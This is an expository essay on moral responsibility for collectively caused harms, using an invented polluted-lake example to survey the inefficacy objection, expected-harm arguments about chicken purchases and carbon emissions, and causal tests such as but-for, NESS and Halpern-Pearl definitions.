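# Individual responsibility for collectively caused harm, and what it implies for regulatory thresholds

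## Harms that many people cause together

A collective harm is one that many acts produce together, though each act alone seems to make little or no difference. Climate change is the usual example. Millions of drivers, households and firms add to the warming, but no single car journey seems to make anyone worse off. Overfishing, urban air pollution and traffic jams are other examples. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person who adds to such a harm does anything wrong. Lawmakers face a related question whenever they exempt small actors whose combined effect is large.

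Much of the modern discussion starts from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does serious harm leaves a victim with a complaint. People can now affect thousands or millions of others by amounts too small for any of them to notice. Many drivers, for instance, see nothing wrong in skipping repairs to the device that cleans their car's exhaust when the fumes spread thinly over a city, though they would think it wrong if all the fumes went to one person. Parfit argued that seeing nothing wrong in the first case is a mistake, and a dangerous one once enough people share it.

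A contributor is anyone whose act adds to the quantity that produces the harm, even if the act doesn't change the outcome. How much one contributor can change depends on the numbers involved, as an invented case illustrates.

### A lake with two thresholds

Suppose a lake's fishery collapses once the total waste discharged into it reaches 100 tonnes a year. Each factory on the shore discharges 6 tonnes a year, and the law applies only to factories that discharge more than 10 tonnes a year.

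The 100-tonne figure is a harm threshold, the total at which the harm occurs or gets worse. It is a fact about the lake, whether or not biologists have discovered it. The 10-tonne figure is a regulatory threshold, the size above which a legal duty applies to a single actor. Lawmakers choose it and can change it. If they lowered it to 5 tonnes, every factory would come under the law, but the harm threshold would still be 100 tonnes.

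With twenty factories on the shore, the total is 120 tonnes and the fishery collapses. All twenty are exempt, so no owner has broken the law. The harm threshold applies to the total discharge, but the regulatory threshold applies to each factory separately. An exemption at 10 tonnes therefore protects the lake only if something also limits the number of exempt factories. Nine factories discharging the full 10 tonnes each would leave the fishery just safe, and a tenth would cause it to collapse. The law also covers a lone factory that discharges 12 tonnes into an otherwise clean lake, even though it does the fishery no damage.

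### Four structures

In the first case, seventeen factories on a shore discharge a total of 102 tonnes, and the fishery collapses. If any one owner had stopped, the total would have been 96 tonnes and the fishery would have survived. Each discharge is therefore a necessary (or pivotal) act, one without which the harm would not have happened, given what everyone else did. When this is true of every contributor, the case is one of joint necessity. Each owner could have prevented the whole collapse, and assigning each a seventeenth of it obscures this. In Parfit's rescue example, a hundred people will die unless the only four available rescuers all join in, but one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, joining counts as saving twenty-five people and leaving counts as saving fifty. On this count, the rescuer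 ought to leave, and fifty more people die as a result.

With twenty factories, no owner has that power. If one stops, the total falls from 120 tonnes to 114. If three stop, it is still 102, and it takes a fourth to bring it down to 96. This is called overdetermination, which means that more people contribute than the harm requires, so no single act is necessary. In Parfit's starkest version, two people shoot the same victim, and either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, but it is much harder to explain why in a way that also applies to the twenty factories.

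*Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) describes a case similar to the lake case. Three residents have been painting their boats with a solvent that is killing the fish, and the fish will survive only if at least two of them stop. One resident cannot save the fish if the other two carry on, and the fish will survive whatever that resident does if the other two stop. Together the three seem to have an obligation to save the fish, but it is unclear that any one of them has it alone. Björnsson adds a variation in which the others are known to refuse and a partial drop in pollution would stress the ecosystem and kill the fish sooner, so a resident who stops alone makes things slightly worse.

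An act can also be unnecessary for a harm because someone else would do the same thing in its place. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and distinguishes it from cases in which the act has only a tiny effect. If a competitor would take over the orders of any factory that closed and produce the same 6 tonnes of waste, no owner could save the fishery by closing, even on the shore with seventeen factories.

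So far the number of factories has been common knowledge, but in January an owner may not know how many others will discharge that year. The owner's 6 tonnes will make the difference between survival and collapse only if exactly sixteen others discharge, because they then raise the total from 96 tonnes to 102. If fifteen or fewer others discharge, the fishery survives either way, and if seventeen or more do, it collapses either way. Each owner therefore has some chance of being necessary for the collapse. How much that chance should count is a question about expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm from an act multiplied by its probability.

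This third structure concerns what the owners know, whereas joint necessity and overdetermination concern how many of them actually discharge. Even if twenty owners discharge in a given year, each may have been uncertain how many would when deciding. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, draw a similar distinction between overkill and threshold cases. In an overkill case, the harm is inevitable whatever the agent does, and the agent knows this or has strong reason to believe it. In a threshold case, the agent has no such assurance. Parents who decline a measles vaccine for their child are usually in a threshold case, because they cannot tell how close their community is to losing herd immunity.

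Many harms have the fourth structure, in which they worsen by degrees with no sharp point of collapse. Sometimes each degree seems too small to notice. The standard case is Drops of Water, which Parfit adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert with intensely painful thirst. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have poured, every man will get at least a tenth of a pint, and Parfit assumes that none of the men could then feel the effect of a thousandth more. Yet the other nine hundred pints plainly matter to them.

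The case is about giving a benefit, but the same puzzle arises when small steps do harm. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, takes up Shelly Kagan's distinction between the underlying quantity (the water in the cart) and the outcome that matters morally (the men's suffering). A single pint certainly changes the amount of water, but it is unclear whether it changes the men's suffering. The same doubt would arise about the lake if two thousand workshops each discharged 60 kilograms and the only effect was to spoil the taste of the town's drinking water, in steps too small for anyone to taste.

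Parfit used two assumptions to test whether a series of steps can matter if no single step does. The first is that a pain cannot become better or worse by an amount the sufferer could not notice. The second is that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so if a man's pain is at least as bad in a second outcome as in a first, and at least as bad in a third as in the second, then it is at least as bad in the third as in the first. If the cart starts with a hundred pints and the rest are added one by one, the first assumption implies that no step makes the pain less bad. The second then implies that the pain after a thousand pints is at least as bad as it was after a hundred, so a full pint relieves a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so one assumption must be false. Parfit rejected the first, holding that a man can mind his pain slightly less without being able to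 tell. Venkatesh reports that critics answer that this is the paradox of the heap, which is a puzzle for everyone, and that it does not prove that some single drop makes a difference.

Real harms are often hard to place among the four kinds. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, classifies climate change as a threshold harm with several unknown tipping points, but acknowledges that other writers treat it as a case of insignificant differences. Kahn also describes compound harms, which need several different ingredients. For example, twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three gives off a gas that kills six people. No single release is necessary for the deaths, and the twenty could prevent them on their own only if all twenty held back.

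### Five questions about responsibility

Someone who asks whether a factory owner is responsible for the lake's collapse may be asking whether the owner's discharge caused it, whether discharging was wrong, whether the owner is to blame, whether the owner must pay, or whether a rule should cover such discharges. The answers to these five questions can differ for the same act.

Causing a harm does not necessarily make someone blameworthy. Until recently, Björnsson's boat painters had no way of knowing that their solvent was killing the fish, so it would be odd to blame them for the deaths in that period. An act may also seem wrong even though it causes no harm. Skjerve and Lavik imagine an airline passenger with a severe nut allergy who is fighting for his life after a reaction, while the man beside him keeps eating peanuts, with every reason to believe that the damage is already done. They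 suspect that most people will find the second man's conduct reprehensible.

Whether someone should help pay for a harm is a separate question from whether they did wrong. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The friend at the car has done nothing wrong. Kutz thinks this friend still owes the gardener a response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the two were having the picnic together.

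Lawmakers may have good reason to regulate people who have done nothing wrong. When there are only five factories on the shore, they discharge 30 tonnes and the fishery is in no danger, but a government that expects fifteen more factories might sensibly begin to limit discharges now. Kahn separates backward-looking responsibility for harm already done from forward-looking responsibility for preventing future harm, and argues that governments are better placed to take on forward-looking responsibility than individuals acting on conscience. An authority can spread the burden fairly and choose one scheme where several would work. People are also more willing to comply when they expect others to do so.

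In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers a person who joins five others in pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside. The sixth push is not needed, but he counts it as a cause of the death because it is unusual and the pusher intends the harm. Skjerve and Lavik object that this turns a fairly plain question about moral principles into a dispute about the concept of causation. One then has to ask first whether the person caused the death, and then whether they did so in a blameworthy way. Their objection is fair, since intention seems more like a reason for blame than part of what makes a push a cause.

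### The inefficacy objection

On the twenty-factory shore, an owner might defend the discharge with what philosophers call the inefficacy objection, the argument that an act cannot be wrong for its effects if the outcome is the same without it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The fishery is certain to collapse, and to collapse just as badly, whether or not this owner discharges.
2. If so, this owner's discharge neither causes the collapse nor risks causing it.
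3. A harm can make an act wrong only if the act causes the harm or risks causing it.
4. Therefore the collapse does not make this owner's discharge wrong.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other owner, so the collapse does not make anyone's discharge wrong.

The argument does not depend on 6 tonnes being a small amount. Venkatesh lists several bad arguments that resemble it, including the argument that a person's impact on a very big problem is comparatively small. A small effect is still an effect, and on the seventeen-factory shore the same 6 tonnes make the whole difference, so step 1 is false there. When nobody knows how many factories will discharge, no owner is entitled to assert step 1. In Drops of Water, whether the corresponding step is true depends on whether relief that nobody can notice counts as relief.

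Some philosophers accept the conclusion, at least for greenhouse gases. Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed the candidate moral principles and found no defensible one that obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He later defended this position with Ewan Kingston. Skjerve and Lavik argue that the later defence rests on a "difference principle", on which an act matters morally only for the difference it makes to which harms and benefits occur. They reply that applying this principle universally would absolve the man with the peanuts.

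Nefsky divides the replies into those that deny the description of the case and those that accept it but reject what supposedly follows. Appeals to expected harm are in the first group and deny step 1. In the second group, some writers reject step 2 because they think an act can cause a harm without being necessary for it. Others reject step 3 and judge the act by the set of acts or the joint project it belongs to.

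The same reply need not work for every case. Nefsky imagines a version of Drops of Water in which a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart, however much people pour. The men's relief is then certain, so it is far from obvious that anyone still has a reason to add a pint. Explaining why people should act while a harm is still preventable is a different problem from explaining why they should avoid contributing to a harm that nobody can prevent any longer. The first problem arises for an owner deciding in January, when the year's total is still open, and the second for an owner with one last tank to empty in December, after the total has passed 100 tonnes and the fishery has gone.

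## Whether a small chance of tipping the balance makes an act wrong

The expected-harm reply to the inefficacy objection relies on the chance that one more contribution, such as an owner's 6 tonnes, will tip the balance. A small chance of doing enormous damage can count against an act as heavily as the certainty of doing a little damage. Most of the dispute is about how large the chance is, and what a person would have to know to dismiss it.

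### Kagan's argument

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) contains the best-known version of the reply. It is a defence of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. The main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Kagan assumes that the bird's suffering outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it, and argues as follows:

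1. A butcher does not order a new chicken after each sale. The butcher orders a fresh crate after some number of sales, T, which might be 25.
2. The butcher wants neither to run short nor to throw away rotting stock, so the crate holds about T chickens.
3. A shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy has about a 1 in T chance of making the difference to whether the butcher orders another crate.
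4. If the shopper does make that difference, about T more chickens suffer.
5. The expected harm of one purchase is therefore 1/T × T, or one chicken's suffering.
6. That outweighs the pleasure of the meal, so the shopper should not buy the chicken.

The shopper does not need to know T, because it cancels out in step 5. More generally, if n people act and one of the acts triggers a total harm B, each act has a 1/n chance of being the trigger and an expected harm of B/n. If the acts also produce a total benefit g, each contributes g/n. Whenever B is greater than g, each act has more expected harm than benefit.

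As Kagan points out, step 3 depends on the day's total rather than on who is the twenty-fifth customer. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the order by walking past, so the case is one of joint necessity. If 67 people buy, none of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. The relevant chance is therefore the chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25, which is 1 in 25 for someone with no special information. Kagan accepts that a shopper who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy would do no expected harm, and that a consequentialist would have no complaint.

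### The owner's chance of being necessary

The lake is simple enough to calculate the chance exactly. Suppose each of the other nineteen factories discharges with probability p, independently of the rest. An owner's discharge is necessary for the collapse if exactly sixteen of the nineteen discharge, and the probability of that is

C(19,16) × p^16 × (1 − p)^3

The first term, 969, is the number of ways to choose sixteen factories out of nineteen. The second is the chance that those sixteen all discharge, and the third is the chance that none of the other three does. Suppose also that a collapse would cost the town $1 million and that an owner could treat the waste for $20,000.

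| Value of p | Average number of others discharging | Chance of being necessary | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.18% | $1,800 |
| 0.85 | 16.2 | 24% | $243,000 |
| 0.99 | 18.8 | 0.08% | $800 |

If all twenty owners discharge and the fishery collapses, the average share of the damage per owner is 5%, or $50,000. The expected harm from one owner's discharge is about a twenty-seventh of that share when p is 0.5, nearly five times that share when p is 0.85, and about a sixtieth of it when p is 0.99. If only expected harm matters, an owner should pay for treatment when p is 0.85 and discharge when p is 0.5 or 0.99.

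The figure for p = 0.5 is low because the fishery is almost certainly safe, and the figure for p = 0.99 is low because it is almost certainly lost. The expected-harm reply is weakest in the second case, where the harmful practice is most firmly established. Twenty owners who all made this calculation would all discharge and destroy a fishery worth $1 million, though four of them could have saved it for $80,000.

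Kagan's 1 in T corresponds to a fourth case, in which the owner has no idea what p is. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, then every number of other dischargers from 0 to 19 is equally likely too. The chance that exactly sixteen others discharge is then 1 in 20, which is the average share. The chance also stays high when the owner is only partly ignorant. An owner who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.99 has a 12% chance of being necessary. The chance falls to 0.08% only if the owner is nearly sure that the other factories will discharge.

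### T-shirts and buffers

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people in real markets often have this kind of knowledge. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and gives the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each customer would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that the chance is far smaller, and that buying a shirt has almost no expected effect on production.

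Budolfson argues that the chance is 1/n only for someone with no evidence about how far the likely total is from the nearest threshold. Shoppers usually have such evidence, because supply chains contain buffers that absorb small changes in demand. For example, supermarkets send out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow and accept whatever price they get. Budolfson adds that buffers need not be large as long as they are reliable, and compares the shopper to a voter in an election where one candidate has a dependable lead. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky made the related point that a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and finances permit, so if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client.

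Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts the T-shirt example but denies that it is typical. A buffer moves thresholds rather than removing them, usually spacing them further apart. A purchase is then less likely to cross one but has a larger effect if it does, and these two changes can offset each other. Budolfson's example of the ranchers is meant to show that they don't. Hedden replies that the example considers only the short term. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to invest next year, and may cause some to switch to sheep or may discourage newcomers from entering the business.

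Hedden also points out that an act's expected effect can make it wrong even when that effect is smaller than the average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one is wrong on these grounds even if it adds only a hundredth of a chicken to expected production. Budolfson therefore has to show that the expected effect is tiny, not just that it is below the average.

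### From a million purchases to one

Whether smaller chances and larger effects offset each other is partly a question of fact. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) agree with Budolfson that nothing guarantees a chance of 1 in T, and start instead from how production responds to large changes in demand. They use Norwood and Lusk's (2011) estimate that the cumulative elasticity of chicken is 0.76, which means that production rises by about 0.76 chickens for every extra chicken people want to buy. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, which puts off some other buyers. On this estimate, a million extra purchases scattered across the United States in one week, only about half a percent of weekly consumption, would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens.

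The expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of the expected effects of the first, the second and so on. If the total is 760,000, the average is 0.76, so one purchase can have almost no expected effect only if others have more than 0.76. Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments that an ordinary shopper's purchase is not one of those with almost no expected effect.

In the parity argument, they point out that a million extra purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and that an average supermarket sells meat from over a thousand chickens a week. This purchase could be far less effective than the others only if three more sales in the same shop would greatly change its effect, or if its effect depended heavily on sales in distant shops. Neither seems likely.

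The uncertainty argument does not need that assumption. However unevenly production responds to sales, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, the shopper still doesn't know what the year's total sales will be. Suppose every total between 9 and 10 billion chickens is equally likely. The expected effect of one more purchase is then the average of a billion possible steps, which is the total rise in production across that range divided by a billion, wherever the jumps occur.

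A more realistic shopper might expect a total of about 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Here Isaacs and colleagues calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.76 − (2 × 0.04), or 0.68, chickens to expected production. The 0.04 is the chance that the total falls within the most likely band one million wide. The 2 comes from assuming that a million extra purchases would never add more than two million chickens in expectation. They warn against taking 0.68 literally. They want to show that the figure for one purchase is not hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the average for many purchases.

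They also show that waste alone does not weaken the effect of a purchase. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell throws away more meat than a shop that orders exactly what it expects to sell, but its orders rise and fall with sales in the same way, so a purchase there has the same effect. If nine out of ten changes in a shop's orders never reached the wholesaler, one purchase would have a tenth of the expected effect, but so would each of a million purchases. This is a serious problem for Budolfson, because the evidence is that a million purchases do have a large effect. He needs a buffer that blocks single purchases much more effectively than it blocks large groups of them, even when the shopper cannot tell which purchases it will block.

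### What a contributor would need to know

A person can dismiss the chance of making a difference only with good evidence about how far the total will be from a threshold. This usually requires knowing where the threshold is and what other people will do. An owner might be certain that all nineteen other factories will discharge, but know only that the fishery collapses at some total between 60 and 160 tonnes, with every value equally likely. The owner's discharge raises the total from 114 tonnes to 120, so it has a 6% chance of causing the collapse. That is slightly more than the average share, even though the owner knows what everyone else will do.

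Hedden argues that people buying chicken know neither of the facts that Richard's customers know. He says he doesn't know even approximately how many chickens the world eats in a year, and he doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds that matter in the long run. He allows that someone ignorant of both numbers could still have reason to think they are far apart, perhaps because the producer arranges things to keep them apart. But he sees little sign of this in an industry with many independent producers. Voters, by contrast, often know from polls roughly how close an election is.

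Buffers also protect a contributor only if demand is predictable. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, questions whether demand is predictable when campaigns are urging people to eat less meat. Someone considering giving up chicken for moral reasons should expect that others may be doing the same, and can't be confident how many.

The knowledge also has to be precise. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a restaurant chain imagined by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, which orders a million chickens a month as long as its sandwich sales stay within a certain range, as they have for ten years. They calculate that even there, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches adds more than 0.08 chickens to expected production. For that figure to fall below 0.001, a customer would have to be over 99% confident that sales will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

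It is easier to know this precisely in a small group. The shopper's uncertainty covers tens of millions of chickens, but when p is 0.99, there is an 83% chance that all nineteen other factories will discharge and a 16% chance that exactly eighteen will. By the test of expected harm, a factory owner therefore has a much better excuse than one shopper among hundreds of millions. This result is uncomfortable because the owner's 6 tonnes are a twentieth of the problem.

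The test also depends on what people know when they act, so its result can differ from a judgment made in hindsight. If p was 0.85 and all twenty factories happened to discharge, no single discharge was necessary for the collapse, but each owner still took a 24% risk of making the difference. Most acts of this kind turn out to do no harm, and Kagan leaves open whether consequentialism counts them as wrong, though he writes that it "condemns" them. Expected harm can explain why an owner should not have discharged, but it can't establish that the owner caused the collapse or how much the owner should pay.

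### Steps too small to notice

Kagan's reply works only if there is at least a chance that one act makes things worse. There seems to be no such chance if each act's effect is too small to notice. In a case Kagan adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so slightly that the victim cannot tell the difference, but all thousand together cause agony. Parfit answered that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Kagan finds this hard to believe, because what is bad about pain is how it feels.

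Kagan argues instead that the case is impossible as described. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers "no" when no switches are on and "yes" when a thousand are. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, he would have to give the same answer at every setting, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change might be very slight, such as reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Any switch that causes such a change is a trigger, and nobody knows which switches are triggers.

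Hedden thinks this argument relies too much on what the victim says. As Nefsky had pointed out, a person's answers might change because of something other than the feeling, such as damage to the body. Hedden replaces it with an argument about the relation "exactly as painful as". This relation is transitive, like Parfit's "at least as bad as", so a chain of exactly equal steps cannot lead from no pain to agony. "Cannot be told apart from" is not transitive, since many undetectable differences can add up to a noticeable one. Hedden also asks why a sufferer's ability to compare two pains should decide whether one is worse. An animal that could not compare its own pains might still suffer more on one day than on another.

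Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, takes the other side. He sets out four plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on what that act changes, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
- An act is wrong only if somebody can be expected to experience harm as a result.
- In some cases no single contribution changes what anyone experiences, although all of them together do.
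- Every act that contributes to the harmful quantity is wrong.

Kagan and Hedden reject the third claim. Spiekermann accepts it because he thinks human perception doesn't register the smallest changes, and he rejects the first claim instead. On his view, an act can be wrong because of what it might cause together with other people's acts. For pain, Hedden's position seems stronger, because the victim's inability to tell two settings apart doesn't show that they hurt equally.

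Other harms may be harder to treat in this way. Nefsky suggests that there might be no precise point at which an overfished population can no longer replenish itself. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), another blog post, answers that only the word "healthy" is imprecise. The fish will have some definite number of offspring, and each fish taken, or every few, slightly worsens the population's prospects.

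Nefsky also describes a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near the next whole kilovolt, a disturbance in the room could change the reading at any moment, so it seems wrong to credit the last tiny increase. According to the post, however, any particular disturbance changes the reading only if the voltage has reached some minimum, and the increase that mattered may have been an earlier one that reached it.

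Nefsky gives a more difficult example, in which two poor communities have equal claims to a large supply of water. A fair division gives them roughly equal amounts, and a few drops either way do not seem to make it less fair. Hedden's argument applies here too, because a chain of exactly equally fair divisions cannot end in an unfair one. But it implies that some drop matters to fairness, which is harder to accept than the claim that some switch matters to pain.

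### When no outcome is worse than the one before

Hedden finds a gap in this reasoning himself. Suppose someone thinks that a job in philosophy is neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. Adding $100 to the philosophy salary improves that job, but may still not make it better than the journalism job. In that case the two jobs cannot have been exactly equal to begin with. Philosophers call such options "on a par". (This has nothing to do with the parity argument about chickens.)

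A series of outcomes can therefore get much worse overall even though no outcome is worse than the one before it. Hedden imagines a torture machine on which each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from throbbing to burning, or back. Each setting is on a par with the one before, although the last is far worse than the first. He thinks climate change may be like this. A little more warming helps some people and animals and harms others, and there may be no exact way to weigh the gains against the losses.

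If so, no single act triggers anything worse, and Kagan's version of the argument fails. Hedden repairs it with a rule called Prospectism, which permits an act only if there is at least one way of completing the incomplete ranking on which no alternative has a higher expected value. Suppose the number of other people who flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. The total will then be between 1 and 1,000 if a person flips, and between 0 and 999 if they don't. Totals from 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so the only difference is that flipping carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a total of 1,000, which means agony, while not flipping carries the same chance of a total of 0, which means almost no pain. Every complete ranking puts agony below almost no pain, so Prospectism forbids flipping.

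The same cancellation produced the 5% figure for the ignorant owner and the average effect in the uncertainty argument. But with parity, the argument relies entirely on the contributor's ignorance. Prospectism would permit a person who knew how many others would flip to flip too, whatever the number was. Prospectism is also controversial, because it sometimes forbids an act that the agent knows will not make the outcome worse. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a principle that would permit flipping. Hedden presents his own conclusion as conditional on Prospectism, or something close to it, being correct.

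### The expected harm of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate change raises a further doubt about whether one act can cross a threshold. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that even if one drive takes the world's emissions past some threshold, other people's constant emissions would have crossed it a fraction of a second later. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a fraction of a second can change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so the two possibilities cancel out.

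Nefsky accepts another way in which a drive could matter. Global emissions may reach a peak and then fall. If the peak happened to coincide with a threshold, later emissions would not have crossed it anyway, so every drive would have made a difference. She thinks this extremely unlikely, but the harm at such a threshold could be large enough to offset the low probability. Isaacs and colleagues think their argument may extend to products that contribute to climate change. If it does, it works without anyone knowing where the thresholds are, as long as people are very unsure how much the world will emit in total and larger totals do much more damage.

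Spiekermann reports Broome's 2012 calculation that the typical lifetime emissions of someone in a developed country can be expected to destroy more than six months of healthy human life. If those emissions came to 800 tonnes, or 10 tonnes a year for eighty years, each tonne would destroy about five and a half hours of healthy life. Spiekermann puts a flight from London to New York at about one tonne and values the damage at a two-digit sum in dollars. He takes that sum from the carbon prices needed to cut emissions effectively, so it measures the cost of solving the problem more directly than the harm a tonne does.

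Dividing a lifetime's harm by 800 also assumes that every tonne does the same expected damage. On that assumption, a drive that emits 30 kilograms takes away about ten minutes of somebody's healthy life. Budolfson would say that the true figure is close to zero.

Nefsky argues that the expected-harm approach has trouble whichever estimate of the expected harm is right. She compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives and one of Green's could produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment. If the expected harm of such a drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, none of Lavish's Sunday drives is wrong. If it is large enough, Green's drive to the woods is wrong too.

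Spiekermann suggests judging a person's emissions over a whole year instead of one drive at a time. This shows Lavish does far more harm than Green, but it doesn't explain why Green's drive is acceptable if an identical drive by Lavish is not. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think both halves of Nefsky's dilemma have good answers. They also argue that any rival theory has to make the strength of people's reasons proportional to expected benefits, because otherwise people cannot use it to decide which collective efforts most deserve their time. By that measure, an evening spent helping to organise a union or lobbying for a better environmental policy is worth much more than one spent arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

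## Measuring one person's share in a jointly caused harm

Expected harm helps an owner decide what to do in January. By December the fishery has collapsed, and the town wants to know who caused the collapse and how much each owner contributed. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed tests that can count an act as a cause even if the harm would have happened without it, and some of these tests also give a number for how much the act contributed. For a single factory on the twenty-factory shore, the main proposals give values from 1/4 to 1/20.

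### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act counts as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Each discharge on the seventeen-factory shore meets this test because all seventeen were needed to destroy the fishery. On the twenty-factory shore, the other nineteen discharges would have destroyed the fishery anyway, so none of the twenty owners counts as having caused the harm, even though only their waste killed the fish.

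The but-for test gives equally strange results for good outcomes. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. Under the test, none of the three helped to cause the rescue. The test can also count too many things as causes. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) points out that a person's birth counts as a cause of whatever that person does in their fifties.

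### The NESS test

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the NESS test, and Richard Wright later developed it in detail. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some group of actual events that was enough for the harm, and the group would not have been enough without it. More formally, an event c is a cause of a harm e if there is a set of events sufficient for e such that:

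1. c belongs to the set;
2. every event in the set actually happened;
3. the set would not be sufficient without c.

On the twenty-factory shore, any seventeen discharges are a sufficient set because they total 102 tonnes, but sixteen are not enough. Each factory belongs to 969 of the 1,140 possible sets of seventeen, so all twenty discharges are causes. By the same test, the unneeded sixth push on the car at the cliff is also a cause, regardless of how unusual the push was or what the pusher intended.

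The test relies heavily on the word "sufficient", which Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that nobody has properly defined. He discusses Wright's example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone is not, so the test seems to count Claire's poisoning as a cause. Wright replies that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and by then she was dead. Halpern answers that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death without that condition, because she dies either from the poison or from something else first.

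### Structural models

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to remove this vagueness by requiring an explicit model. The model lists a set of variables, with equations that show how each depends on the others. For the lake, let D₁ to D₂₀ be the twenty discharges, each either 6 or 0, and let C be 1 if the fishery collapses:

C = 1 if D₁ + D₂ + … + D₂₀ ≥ 100, and C = 0 otherwise.

In plain words, an act is a cause if the harm would have depended on it had some other things been different. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the original definition, from 2001. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

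1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a setting w for some group W of the other variables, such that (a) φ is false when X is x′ and W is w, and (b) φ is true when X is x and W is w, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

To show that factory 1 is a cause, let W be the discharges of factories 2, 3 and 4, and set them to 0. The total is then 102 tonnes if factory 1 discharges and 96 if it doesn't. The same reasoning works for the other nineteen.

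Part (b) deals with cases like Pamela's. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Likewise, if the model records when the fishery collapsed, one last tank that an owner empties afterward is not a cause of the collapse.

However, allowing imaginary changes to the other variables has odd results. Suppose candidate A gets 17 votes, candidate B gets 2, and a third candidate gets none. The original definition makes the two votes for B causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had chosen the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and one more switch from B to the third candidate would have produced a tie. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) discusses this case and restricts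 the setting w to values that the variables actually had. Under the modified definition, no single factory on the twenty-factory shore is a cause of the collapse. Any four together are a cause, because four factories would have had to act differently to save the fishery, and each factory is "part of a cause".

The definitions differ more seriously when one contribution is larger than another. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under both definitions. If it takes 50, both are causes under the original definition and parts of a cause under the modified one. If it takes 80, A is the only cause under the modified definition. Under the original definition, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 40 kilograms, but not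 if A's only options were 100 and nothing.

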